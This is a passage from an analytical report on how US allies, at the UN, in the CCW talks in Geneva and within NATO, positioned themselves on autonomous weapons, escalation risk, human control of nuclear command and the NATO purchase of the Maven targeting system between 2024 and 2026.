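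The list of sponsors shows limited allied enthusiasm. Belgium was the only NATO member among the 2025 sponsors named by Stop Killer Robots, though most NATO members co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI in the same weeks. Voting for a resolution is a weaker commitment than sponsoring it, and many allies seem to have been willing to let the subject advance without leading it.

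Governments could more easily vote for the 2026 call because the word "instrument" can mean either a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and the call did not require them to choose. The Red Cross later urged states to deliver on "the call by 163 states" to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. The figure is correct, but some of those states may have wanted a non-binding document.

In a submission to the UN in May 2024, Japan said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that work without any human involvement, 日本時事新聞 reports. It asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding provisions, and said rules would work only if they came from consensus and included the countries with the most advanced technology. Japan's neighbours include North Korea, Russia and China, none of which has voted for the latest resolution. A treaty without them would restrict Japan but not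 the forces it worries about most. This reasoning does not depend on American policy, and Japan published it eight months before Trump returned to office.

Support for a treaty grew quickly during the same period, despite American opposition. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and by March 2026 the number had passed 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Most of the growth in March came from a group of African states and others, so it is weak evidence of US allies' views.

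### What governments proposed for the Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference about every five years. The seventh, in Geneva from 16 November 2026, had to decide what would follow the expert group's three-year mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a treaty by the end of that year, but this was no longer achievable, and governments were arguing over whether to start negotiating one.

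In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a protocol. They left the negotiators to decide which weapons to ban. Belgium, the only NATO member among them, warned at the UN that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW. Later that month Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable for reaching the same result. The United States responded on 4 November with a paper arguing for a non-binding document.

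| Plan | What it would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal form is open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

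The American paper was more cooperative than the speech American diplomats gave at the UN a year earlier, in which they rejected any UN attempt to control AI. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States argued that governments could apply a voluntary document without waiting for ratification and update it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomy, if used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

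Some of those arguments fit a policy of rapid fielding, since armed forces can adapt a voluntary text to whatever they buy next. But the United States had preferred non-binding rules for years before Hegseth's memo. In Geneva it proposed five more years of work on rules for autonomous weapons, which suggests it wanted the talks to continue. Supporters of a treaty saw the long timetable as a delaying tactic. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

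### Where the allies stood in Geneva

By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Press accounts range from nearly 100 to more than 100. All of these counts are well short of the 163 states that had voted for negotiations on an "instrument" in October. Part of the gap may come from countries that are not parties to the CCW, but some governments may also support talks without wanting a treaty.

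The fullest account of individual allies' positions comes from The Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). It lists the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that resisted a new law and argued for a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO states, along with Ukraine, China and Iran, said they supported or were open to a new protocol.

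These two claims are in tension, because three of the governments that reportedly resisted are among the largest in European NATO. Both could be true if those governments preferred a voluntary text but would have accepted a protocol that everyone else wanted. The account does not quote the six governments or describe their actions in the closed meetings, so it is reasonable evidence of their preference but only weak evidence of how hard they pushed for it.

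Australia is not on that list of resisters, nor did it join the seven states that proposed a treaty. It helped write the 2023 draft articles and so had accepted both prohibitions and regulations based on existing law, but this does not show whether it would want them in a treaty. Norway, a NATO member that borders Russia, was clearer. It told the First Committee in October that it wanted "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", which Washington opposed.

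Geography probably still made other allies cautious. Al-Monitor notes that the March talks in Geneva came soon after several European countries left the treaty banning landmines because of the threat from Russia. A government that has just given up one weapons ban for that reason is unlikely to rush into another. But in a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The exact figure should be treated with caution because the sponsor had an interest in the result, but a British minister who openly blocked a treaty would probably have had to justify it to the public.

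### How Russia and the United States shaped the mandate

Russia disrupted the conference from the first morning by blocking the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had reported the day before that the fight would be over whether and when the European Union, which attends as an observer, could speak. The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Russia had used the same tactic without an American example in November 2024, when its objections to civil society participation forced the parties to hold their annual meeting informally.

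Schialer's plan for a protocol had a clear majority early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates then dismantled it in closed meetings. By Thursday evening the main parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed on. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, which few delegates seemed to understand.

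Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions through the night. They replaced the proposed protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, and dropped the presumption that it would become a protocol. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer meant that the result would be a treaty, and the United States could probably have accepted the wording. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

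Løvold holds Washington and Moscow jointly responsible because both had spent the week weakening the text. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats who spoke to The Guardian accused Russia of filibustering and bad faith but said American delegates were looking for a way to reach consensus. The two accounts agree on most of the facts. The United States worked to prevent a commitment to binding rules, while Russia also fought over wording that carried no commitment. In Løvold's timeline, Russia demanded the last and weakest changes.

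The final mandate gives the expert group until 2028 to work out an instrument by consensus. The group will examine how existing law applies, what measures would help governments comply, and whether the law needs further development. It must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group meets for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027.

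This is some progress on the 2023 mandate, which asked for elements rather than a full document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that the work would clarify which weapons governments can prohibit and which they can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. His description keeps the two-tier idea, although its key words were cut from the text at the end. Washington did not get its five-year timetable or a promise that the result would be voluntary, but it kept its veto, as did every other country.

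### A break with Washington, or shelter behind it

The United States and its allies split in the UN votes on autonomous weapons because the United States changed its vote. In 2024 it voted with them for talks, but by 2026 it was on the other side, with Russia, North Korea, Belarus and Israel. Allies that kept voting yes were continuing their earlier policy, and the resolutions they supported left open the legal form of any rules. Belgium and Norway did oppose Washington on the most important question in Geneva, which was whether to start negotiating binding rules, but nothing suggests that they did so because of the speed-first policy.

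If The Guardian's account is right, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea disagreed with Washington about whether the UN should discuss autonomous weapons but agreed about what kind of document should result, so they did not break with it. Japan already held that view of the document before 2025. None of these governments needed to accept the adoption-first framing to end up near the American position on a treaty.

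Another possible explanation is that American opposition spared these allies a choice they did not want, since the consensus rule lets any country block a protocol. If no country had objected in November, the allies would have had to block the protocol themselves or accept negotiations and later decide whether to join. Blocking it would have displeased close partners and voters, while accepting negotiations would have displeased their armed forces. Because other countries stopped the treaty, the allies could support talks in New York and state a preference for voluntary rules in Geneva without having to make that choice.

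The allies did not have to decide whether to accept a protocol on autonomous weapons, but US opposition was probably not needed for that result. Russia rejected even the word "negotiate" and would almost certainly have blocked a protocol that the United States supported. US opposition did mean that a European or Asian government with doubts was not alone with Russia. It also made a treaty less valuable to everyone, because the largest Western military power would probably have stayed outside it. No public evidence shows that any ally asked the United States to object on its behalf or was glad that it did.

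The next two years could show which allies merely prefer voluntary rules and which would refuse a treaty. The expert group has to make its recommendation on legal form by 2028, and each ally will have to decide whether to support a binding protocol, oppose it or stay quiet again. Treaty supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold already argues for this. No country would have a veto there, so neither Russia nor the United States could block a treaty, and each ally would have to state its own position on joining.

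## Escalation risk and human control of nuclear weapons

Human control of individual weapons does not rule out escalation, which arises when two armed forces react to each other and can happen while people are in charge on both sides. A government can therefore require a person to approve every attack and still have no policy on how quickly one attack may lead to another. In 2025 most of the larger US allies told the UN that military AI could cause escalation, but only a few cited speed as a cause. The United Kingdom and France joined the United States in voting against a UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. No other NATO member voted against it, nor did Japan, South Korea or Australia.

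### How faster systems shorten the time to decide

Military planners often describe combat as a loop in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. AI can shorten the loop by identifying a threat in sensor data and suggesting a response within seconds. The force that finishes the loop first gains an advantage, so both sides have reason to respond quickly and to fear waiting.

In a hypothetical standoff between two navies in a narrow strait, software on one ship classifies an approaching drone as an attacker and recommends shooting it down. The captain has less than a minute to decide, and agrees. The other navy's software detects the launch and recommends a strike on the ship's radar, and an officer there agrees too. A person has approved each shot, but nobody has had time to ask whether the drone was merely lost, and neither government has had time to call the other. Leaders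 need that time to compare a warning with a second source, or to stop an exchange after the first shots.

A leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming nuclear missiles. According to Klare, many experts fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems that inform nuclear decisions and lead to a hasty launch. Even if a president personally gave the order, it could be based on a machine's error.

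Faster analysis could also reduce the risk of escalation. If software examines satellite images in minutes instead of hours, leaders could use the time saved to check the results. Several governments told the UN Secretary-General that AI could help calm conflicts by giving a clearer picture of events, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). The benefit depends on how commanders use the extra time, and a force that expects its enemy to move first will probably act sooner instead of checking.

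In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) found that military AI does not by itself make nuclear use more likely, because escalation depends mainly on what an attack hits and how many people it kills. But speed and opaque software leave more room for misperception, and commanders may struggle to tell a malfunction from enemy interference. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, carried out the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Experts at a closed workshop who considered a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to striking back with conventional weapons. The attack was hypothetical, so their restraint is weak evidence of what governments would do in a real one.

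Kunertova advises NATO to agree on escalation thresholds and response triggers, and to delegate command authority in advance for situations that leave little time. She wants to prevent both escalation and paralysis. However, an officer with advance authority would not have to consult political leaders during the crisis, which removes one of the pauses that might stop escalation. NATO's principles on human control would allow this as written, because a human would still have made the decision, only earlier.

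### What allies told the Secretary-General

The Secretary-General asked governments in February 2025 for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. He published the 31 national replies that arrived by 11 April, nine months before Hegseth's memo. They therefore record what allies thought before the speed-first policy was written down.

Ten NATO members answered in time, but the United States, Canada, Poland and Türkiye did not. Many of the members that missed the deadline went on to sponsor the UN resolution on military AI, so missing it is little indication of a government's opinion. Australia sent its views in a separate submission, four months late (Australia, 2025).

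| Government | Sources of escalation it named | Remedies it proposed | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Shorter decision times, opaque systems, operators' excessive trust | New communication channels, confidence-building measures, arms control agreements | Will keep "human political control" of its own weapons |
| France | "Escalation scenarios" when AI is "in the wrong hands" | "Confidence-building and risk reduction measures" | Not mentioned |
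| Germany | AI in nuclear command and control | International coordination and research | Warned of "serious repercussions" for stability |
| Netherlands | Faster decisions, AI analyses that do not match military intentions | Dialogue, testing, training | Not mentioned |
| Japan | Bias, unintended consequences | Transparency as a confidence-building measure | Welcomed the 2022 pledge by three nuclear powers |
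| South Korea | Opaque systems, bias, overreliance on AI | Confidence-building measures, exchanges of information | Repeated the wording of the 2022 pledge |
| Australia | None | Sharing strategies and lessons learned | Not mentioned |

The British government wrote the most about speed. It warned that AI could "compress decision times dramatically, tax the limits of human understanding" and require responses "at machine speed". It also warned that a "rush to adopt AI capabilities to gain strategic advantage" could lead countries to use AI in unsafe or otherwise unacceptable ways. Hegseth later called moving too slowly the greater danger. But the British also wanted "ambitious adoption" of AI in their own forces, so they were not asking anyone to go slowly.

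The Dutch government described speed and scale as both the main military benefits of AI and reasons for concern. It said AI could "unintentionally contribute to escalation" and might favour the attacker, because it is hard to build defences against tools that change so quickly. It also argued that more human control does not always make the use of AI more responsible.

The European Union mentioned shorter decision times in its submission, though France and Germany did not in their own replies. It made almost the same argument as the Dutch and added that speed makes it harder to retain human judgment and control over force. Greece linked the "accelerated pace of decision-making" directly to unintended escalation.

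South Korea feared that opaque AI software, and operators who trust it too much, could cause miscalculation, but it hoped that AI could also help prevent it by improving analysis of other countries' behaviour, so that governments detect danger earlier. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, so the country has an obvious interest in fast warning. South Korea also said that "overly risk-centric" discussions could stifle innovation.

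Australia did not mention escalation, miscalculation, the pace of combat or nuclear weapons. The closest it came was a call to consider how AI "will affect State behaviour". Six months later it endorsed the A Coruña text, which names escalation as a risk, so the omission does not mean that Australia refuses to discuss escalation.

Lithuania also left out escalation, and its position was closest to the later American argument. It warned against "unnecessary excessive restrictions" on AI innovation, especially if irresponsible states refuse to accept limits. Lithuania borders Russian territory and Belarus, which is enough to explain that view without any American influence.

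### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

Governments discussed the Secretary-General's report at the Geneva exchanges in June 2026. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs wanted the opening session to give everyone a "shared baseline", according to the agenda in its *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (2026). Participants could also discuss a recent war, as American forces had used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, during the airstrikes on Iran between February and April.

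In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) reports that many governments and campaigners linked faster combat decisions to unintended escalation and civilian deaths. They argued that people would have less time to make informed judgments and that AI errors and malfunctions would become more likely. Most of the discussion was about conventional war, but many participants insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

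Klare does not attribute these warnings to particular allies, so the meeting is better evidence of a common concern than of any one government's position. He names only one allied official, the South Korean ambassador Song Si-Jin, who proposed that governments use the following months to consider what the General Assembly should do next. South Korea, at least, was still working to keep the subject on the UN's agenda in Washington's absence.

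Participants agreed on the problem more easily than on a remedy. They discussed a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and simple information exchanges. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Most participants wanted more consultations, but Vestner and Cleobury expect that a permanent forum will be difficult to set up because the great powers are reluctant. That reluctance would most weaken confidence-building measures against escalation, since a crisis line is of little use unless the likely opponents are on it.

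### The vote on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. Members demanded that "human control and oversight" of these systems continue until nuclear weapons no longer exist. They also encouraged governments to study the dangers together and called on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep humans in ultimate control.

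The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed countries, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote no.

Britain and France had both sponsored the general resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted that same day over American opposition, so they were not simply following Washington's policy on AI. They disagreed with most of the other sponsors only on nuclear weapons, most likely because they have such weapons themselves. The nuclear resolution was the first on its subject, so no earlier vote shows whether Washington would have supported one before 2025.

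No ally without nuclear weapons voted against the resolution, but many probably abstained. It received 49 fewer votes than the general text on military AI. Its total was almost the same as the 119 votes for the annual resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, a resolution that NATO members generally oppose. The similar totals suggest that the AI resolution was supported mainly by countries that already favor nuclear disarmament, while governments under American nuclear protection abstained.

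Reaching Critical Will lists explanations of vote from Australia and Japan, but none from South Korea or any NATO member without nuclear weapons. Members also voted separately on two paragraphs. Neither paragraph drew more than eight votes against in the committee or the Assembly, so few if any allies opposed them.

Abstaining suited these governments. Japan and South Korea had both told the Secretary-General that they favoured human control of nuclear decisions, so a vote against the resolution would have contradicted their own position. An ally that voted yes would have supported a public demand on the country whose weapons protect it.

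### The pledge of 2022

The three Western nuclear powers, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, had already promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise at the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of these weapons.

"Informing" is the most demanding word in this promise because it extends human involvement beyond the launch order to the warnings and assessments that reach a leader beforehand. Corrupted data or a misread sensor would do its damage at that earlier stage. The three governments did not promise to keep AI out of these systems, and they did not say how much checking counts as involvement.

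The United Kingdom has since restated the principle most clearly, saying in its 2025 submission that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times". This promise is firm about who decides but narrower than the pledge, because political leaders could control the final decision while relying on automated warnings.

France did not mention nuclear weapons in its submission to the Secretary-General. But about seven months earlier, in September 2024, France and all other EU members had endorsed the Seoul summit's text, which included a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear use. France thereby reaffirmed that principle, and its later vote against the UN resolution did not withdraw the pledge.

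The United States also endorsed the Seoul text, but under the previous administration. Hegseth's January 2026 memo does not repeat the pledge, though it was not written as a policy on nuclear command. The closest recent assurance is Trump's remark to a magazine in April 2026 that a president has to make lethal decisions. That supports human control over a launch, but does not address the human role in producing the warning. It also carries less weight than a commitment at a treaty conference.

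### Accepting the principle and opposing the resolution

Reaching Critical Will lists France, the United Kingdom and the United States together among the governments that explained their votes, which suggests they made a joint statement. Judging by the resolution's wording and the three governments' behaviour on other nuclear texts, they may have had several reasons to vote no even if they accepted the principle.

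They made the pledge themselves about their own weapons, and each can decide what the pledge requires. The resolution was a demand from an Assembly whose members mostly have no nuclear weapons. It was not binding, but other governments could later cite it when asking for proof of compliance. A nuclear power would be reluctant to give that proof because details of its command systems could help an enemy attack those systems.

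The resolution was also broader than the 2022 pledge. The pledge applies to actions critical to a nuclear decision, whereas the Assembly asked for human oversight of entire command and communications systems. These systems probably contain routine automation, such as software that routes messages or detects faults, so a cautious lawyer might object to the broader wording. But a government that already keeps people involved in "informing" a decision would have little to change in practice.

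The three governments may have objected to the resolution on AI mainly because they saw it as another disarmament text, rather than because of AI. The Assembly tied its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and the three governments regularly contest disarmament resolutions. In the same session they asked for recorded votes on texts about reducing nuclear danger, the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and a convention against their use.

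These reasons make the vote understandable, but if Britain, France or the United States now asks Russia to accept human control of nuclear decisions, it will have to explain why it opposed a resolution that called for the same thing. Japan had praised the three for their pledge and urged Russia and China, the other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to make the same commitment. The resolution made a similar demand of every nuclear-armed state, and the three voted against it alongside Russia and North Korea. They could have voted yes, or abstained, and recorded their objections to the wording.

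## NATO's own policy and purchases

NATO's members agreed on principles for military AI in 2021, and by July 2024, before Trump returned to office, they had also agreed that NATO should use generative AI "as soon as possible". Since his return, NATO has bought an American system that helps officers choose targets, and its members have set deadlines for adopting new technology. They repeated the principles in June 2025 but left them out of their July 2026 summit declaration, which mentions AI only as something to adopt. No public text shows that they have withdrawn the principles.

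### How NATO makes AI policy

NATO decides by consensus, so a strategy or summit declaration needs the agreement of all 32 members. Twenty-five countries signed the Paris declaration of February 2025 on AI-enabled weapons, promising not to let an autonomous weapon make life-and-death decisions completely outside human control. Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States signed, according to Defense News' *Survival of the quickest* (2025). NATO could not have adopted the same promise without their agreement.

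The principles are political commitments. In its 2021 strategy, NATO called them a "baseline" for members and said they do not replace existing national or international commitments. A member can therefore set stricter rules for its own forces. The strategy contains no penalty for a member that does less than the principles require. Members also develop almost all of their own military equipment, so NATO's policy takes effect mainly through each government's national rules. NATO itself has to apply the principles to what it buys for its own headquarters and agencies.

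### The Principles of Responsible Use

| Principle | What NATO and its members promised in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable and transparent, with ways to review its methods and sources |
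| Reliability | Give each application a well-defined use, and test its safety, security and robustness throughout its life |
| Governability | Allow appropriate interaction between people and machines, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in software and data |

None of NATO's six principles uses the phrase "human control". A force could satisfy all six without having a person approve each attack, as long as someone remained responsible and could deactivate the system if it went wrong. The wording is close to American policy at the time. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) points out that the principles strongly reflect the five that the Pentagon had adopted a year earlier.

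NATO's principles apply to every kind of AI, including software that only recommends a target, and in that respect they go further than Directive 3000.09. NATO also promised to assess the risks or impact of an AI capability before deploying it. In 2022 NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board to help put the principles into practice.

Members revised the 2021 strategy in July 2024, after generative AI had become widely available. In the new version, NATO described it as "vital" to use generative AI and similar new models as soon as possible "where applicable". That statement is limited to those models and is not a general instruction to field autonomous weapons quickly. NATO was already interested in speed in 2021, when one aim of its strategy was to "accelerate and mainstream AI adoption".

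The 2024 strategy repeatedly refers to the principles and recommends accelerating "the responsible adoption of AI capabilities in a responsible manner". Members also called the safety concerns about new AI significant, "particularly for military use". They wanted common standards, review procedures and a network of test centres to check whether applications meet the principles. Under this strategy, testing is part of adopting AI, whereas Hegseth later treated it partly as an obstacle.

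Members also agreed in the strategy that responsible adoption should reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI". Washington would probably not accept that commitment today, given its later objections to UN work on AI.

### The purchase of Maven

On 25 March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations from its headquarters in Belgium, SHAPE. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists "intelligence fusion and targeting", planning and faster decision-making among the system's uses.

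Maven combines data from satellites, reconnaissance drones, intercepted signals and soldiers' reports into one picture. Its models look for patterns and mark likely targets. *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, gives the example of a Russian airborne division based in Pskov, about 30 kilometres from the Estonian border. If the division moved, Maven would flag the movement, show which NATO forces were nearby and suggest which of them to send. Officers can do in minutes what used to take hours, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, which draws on reporting by The Times.

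NCIA bought the system six months after outlining its requirement, and called the procurement one of the fastest in NATO's history. The agency negotiated directly with Palantir and held no competition, according to the Bulgarian article. Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026) reports that NATO has not disclosed the price.

The speed-first policy probably did not cause the purchase. NATO must have set out its requirement in about September 2024, before the US election, and it completed the deal more than nine months before Hegseth's memo. American influence more plausibly came from the US military's existing use of Maven. US commands around the world already relied heavily on it, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025), and officers who use the same software can plan together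 more easily. The allies went ahead while they were quarrelling with Washington over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. NATO bought Maven for its common headquarters even though France and Germany have kept it out of their own armed forces.

NATO staff first used Maven in an exercise in May 2025. It reached what NATO (2026) calls "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, and it now has security clearance for classified networks. According to the Bulgarian article, "technical" means that NATO may run the system in exercises and operations, but not that every data feed is connected or that all the staff are trained. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* leaves the word out and quotes Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the project, who said NATO could now use Maven "for everything, including exercises, missions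 and activities".

### Who decides on a target

NCIA's announcement lists targeting as one of Maven's functions but does not state who approves a target. The Bulgarian article describes the software's output as a proposal that nobody has to follow. Vice Admiral Morley similarly told Janes that AI should be a way of "enhancing decision making" under clear constraints, and that NATO was still "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports that David described an advantage in people and machines making decisions as a team.

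These descriptions put Maven among decision-support systems, which NATO's principles cover. NCIA described the system as safe and secure without mentioning the principles or the risk assessment that NATO had promised to carry out before deploying AI. NATO may have done the assessment and kept it confidential, as armies often do with assessments of targeting systems.

A strike based on one of Maven's proposals would normally use a member state's weapons and troops, so that state's own rules would also apply, and they could be stricter than NATO's. But a national rule that a human must approve the attack does not determine how much of the underlying evidence that person sees. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, told The Times that in a war the whole targeting process would go through his company's software. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, the officer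 who approves a strike and the officer who checks it could both rely on the same analysis.

### The deadlines agreed in The Hague

At their summit in The Hague on 25 June 2025, NATO leaders endorsed the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) to adopt new technology faster. They wanted to win what the plan calls a "technology adoption race", because rivals were closing the gap and companies were developing products faster than armed forces could buy them. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, then NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, also spoke of a "tech race" when explaining the plan to Euronews (2025).

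Governments agreed to three time limits:

- They should need about 3 months for market research.
- Once they have found possible products, they should finish testing and integration within 12 months.
- The whole process, from identifying a need to bringing a product into their armed forces, should take no more than 24 months.

All of these apply only "in general", and the timeline may change with the product and its maturity. Maven would have met the overall limit, since about 21 months passed between NATO's requirement and full technical capability. A NATO official called the target achievable, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*. The plan covers new technology as a whole and does not single out AI. Members are responsible for carrying it out, so it can shorten a government's procurement only if that government changes its own procedures.

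NATO members agreed to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks" so that they could "fail fast". A defence ministry that orders a product before specifying every detail, for example, risks losing money and time if the product turns out to be useless. Hegseth accepted a different risk, "imperfect alignment", which could mean that a system in use does something its commanders did not intend.

The two kinds of risk are harder to separate in practice, because testers who have 12 months may have to approve software they would rather study for 18. To speed up testing, NATO planned permanent test ranges and awarded badges to products that pass. It also encouraged members to recognise each other's certificates, which saves time but makes each government more dependent on how carefully the others test.

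In the same section on risk, leaders promised to adopt new products in accordance with the Principles of Responsible Use. This promise is the strongest evidence that NATO kept its older commitments after Trump's return. The plan needed American consent, so Washington accepted the principles as a condition of rapid adoption less than seven months before Hegseth issued his memo. Even so, the plan's language is the closest NATO has come to the adoption-first framing, because speed is its main purpose and the principles take up part of one sentence. But members mostly wanted to remove barriers in contracts, financing and procurement, and they did not describe the principles as a barrier.

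A year later, at the Ankara summit, leaders endorsed an Innovation Scale-Up Package to help new suppliers find customers, investors and factories. The table compares the Hague plan with this package (NATO, 2026).

| Subject | Rapid Adoption Action Plan, June 2025 | Innovation Scale-Up Package, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 24 months "in general" | Repeats the deadline |
| Testing | 12 months, with new test ranges | Fast contracts for "tested solutions"; trials at the ranges under way |
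| Certification | Voluntary recognition of other members' standards | Help for suppliers with existing certification rules |
| Principles of Responsible Use | Adoption must follow them | Not mentioned |

The package builds on the plan and refers to it several times. Members had little reason to repeat every condition in a text about private capital and spare factory space, although a government that cared strongly about the principles could have asked for a clause on them. The help with certification suggests members still expect suppliers to meet the existing rules, and nothing in the package resembles Hegseth's board for waiving requirements.

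NATO has apparently not replaced its 2024 AI strategy, though it has published other relevant texts in 2026. On 18 November it presented its first common strategy for next-generation communications networks, which emphasises using AI and quantum technology to protect military communications. The crisis arrangements that Kunertova recommends to the alliance do not commit any member.

### What leaders signed in Ankara

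*The Ankara Summit Declaration*, which NATO leaders issued on 8 July 2026, devotes half a sentence to AI. After a list of weapons and other equipment, the leaders wrote that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". The declaration does not mention responsible use, human control, testing or any other limit on AI.

The declaration's silence on human control does not prove that the allies have adopted Washington's priorities. The text has only six paragraphs and fewer than 500 words. It does not mention international law either, and no one would conclude from that omission that NATO has abandoned the laws of war. The leaders also did not delete an existing NATO commitment to human control, because the 2021 principles never used the phrase.

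Comparisons with earlier summits have to allow for the declarations' different lengths. *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026), a commentary from Dublin City University, contrasts Ankara's six clauses with the nearly forty points that leaders adopted in Washington in 2024. A declaration of that length has room for qualifications that a one-page text lacks. The Ankara declaration follows the short 2025 one from The Hague much more closely, in some places almost word for word. In 2025 leaders promised to "work to eliminate defence trade barriers among Allies", and in 2026 to "continue our work" on the same task.

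Leaders can still omit a subject deliberately. The Dublin commentary finds it notable that neither the declaration nor the leaders' statements mentioned Ukraine's membership of NATO, which is openly disputed. To show that an omission on AI was deliberate, one would need an earlier draft with a phrase that a member later had removed, or an official's account of such a disagreement. A decision to cancel the principles would be stronger evidence. Without any of these, the omission shows at most that leaders had room for one point about AI and chose adoption. All 32 governments accepted that choice, including the 24 that had endorsed recommendations on testing and human judgment at A Coruña five months earlier.

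Washington may also have influenced the declaration indirectly. Trump dominated the politics of the Ankara summit, according to the Dublin commentary, and the short format leaves less room for disputes with him. If other leaders prefer short declarations partly for that reason, American policy has left less space for principles without anyone having to object to them.

The leaders' spending decisions will probably affect the use of AI more than their half-sentence about models. They agreed to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone defences over five years (NATO, 2026). Even cautious governments may accept supervised weapons that fire at incoming drones without approval for each shot, and the principles would allow such weapons if the crew could switch them off.

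### What officials have said about human control

In a speech on 23 November 2026, four months after the Ankara summit, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, stressed the need to maintain human control over decisions made with the help of AI, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*. Adevărul's *Șeful NATO* reports that he addressed NATO's Parliamentary Assembly in Berlin that day. Cotidianul paraphrases his remark in a single Romanian sentence, so he may have used a looser English expression, such as "human oversight". Either way, he was talking about decisions that people make with AI, which would include the use of Maven. The speech does not bind members, but it is evidence that NATO's leadership had not dropped the subject after the summit.

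Two days later Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of modernising NATO's forces, emphasised the opposite danger, telling journalists in Brussels that the allies would certainly lose the war if they slowed everything down, AFP reported in Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*. He described drones in Ukraine that carry their own processors and can find a target from a description without human intervention. In April he had written that AI "condemns" slow and overly procedural organisations, according to El Español's *La historia no espera* (2026).

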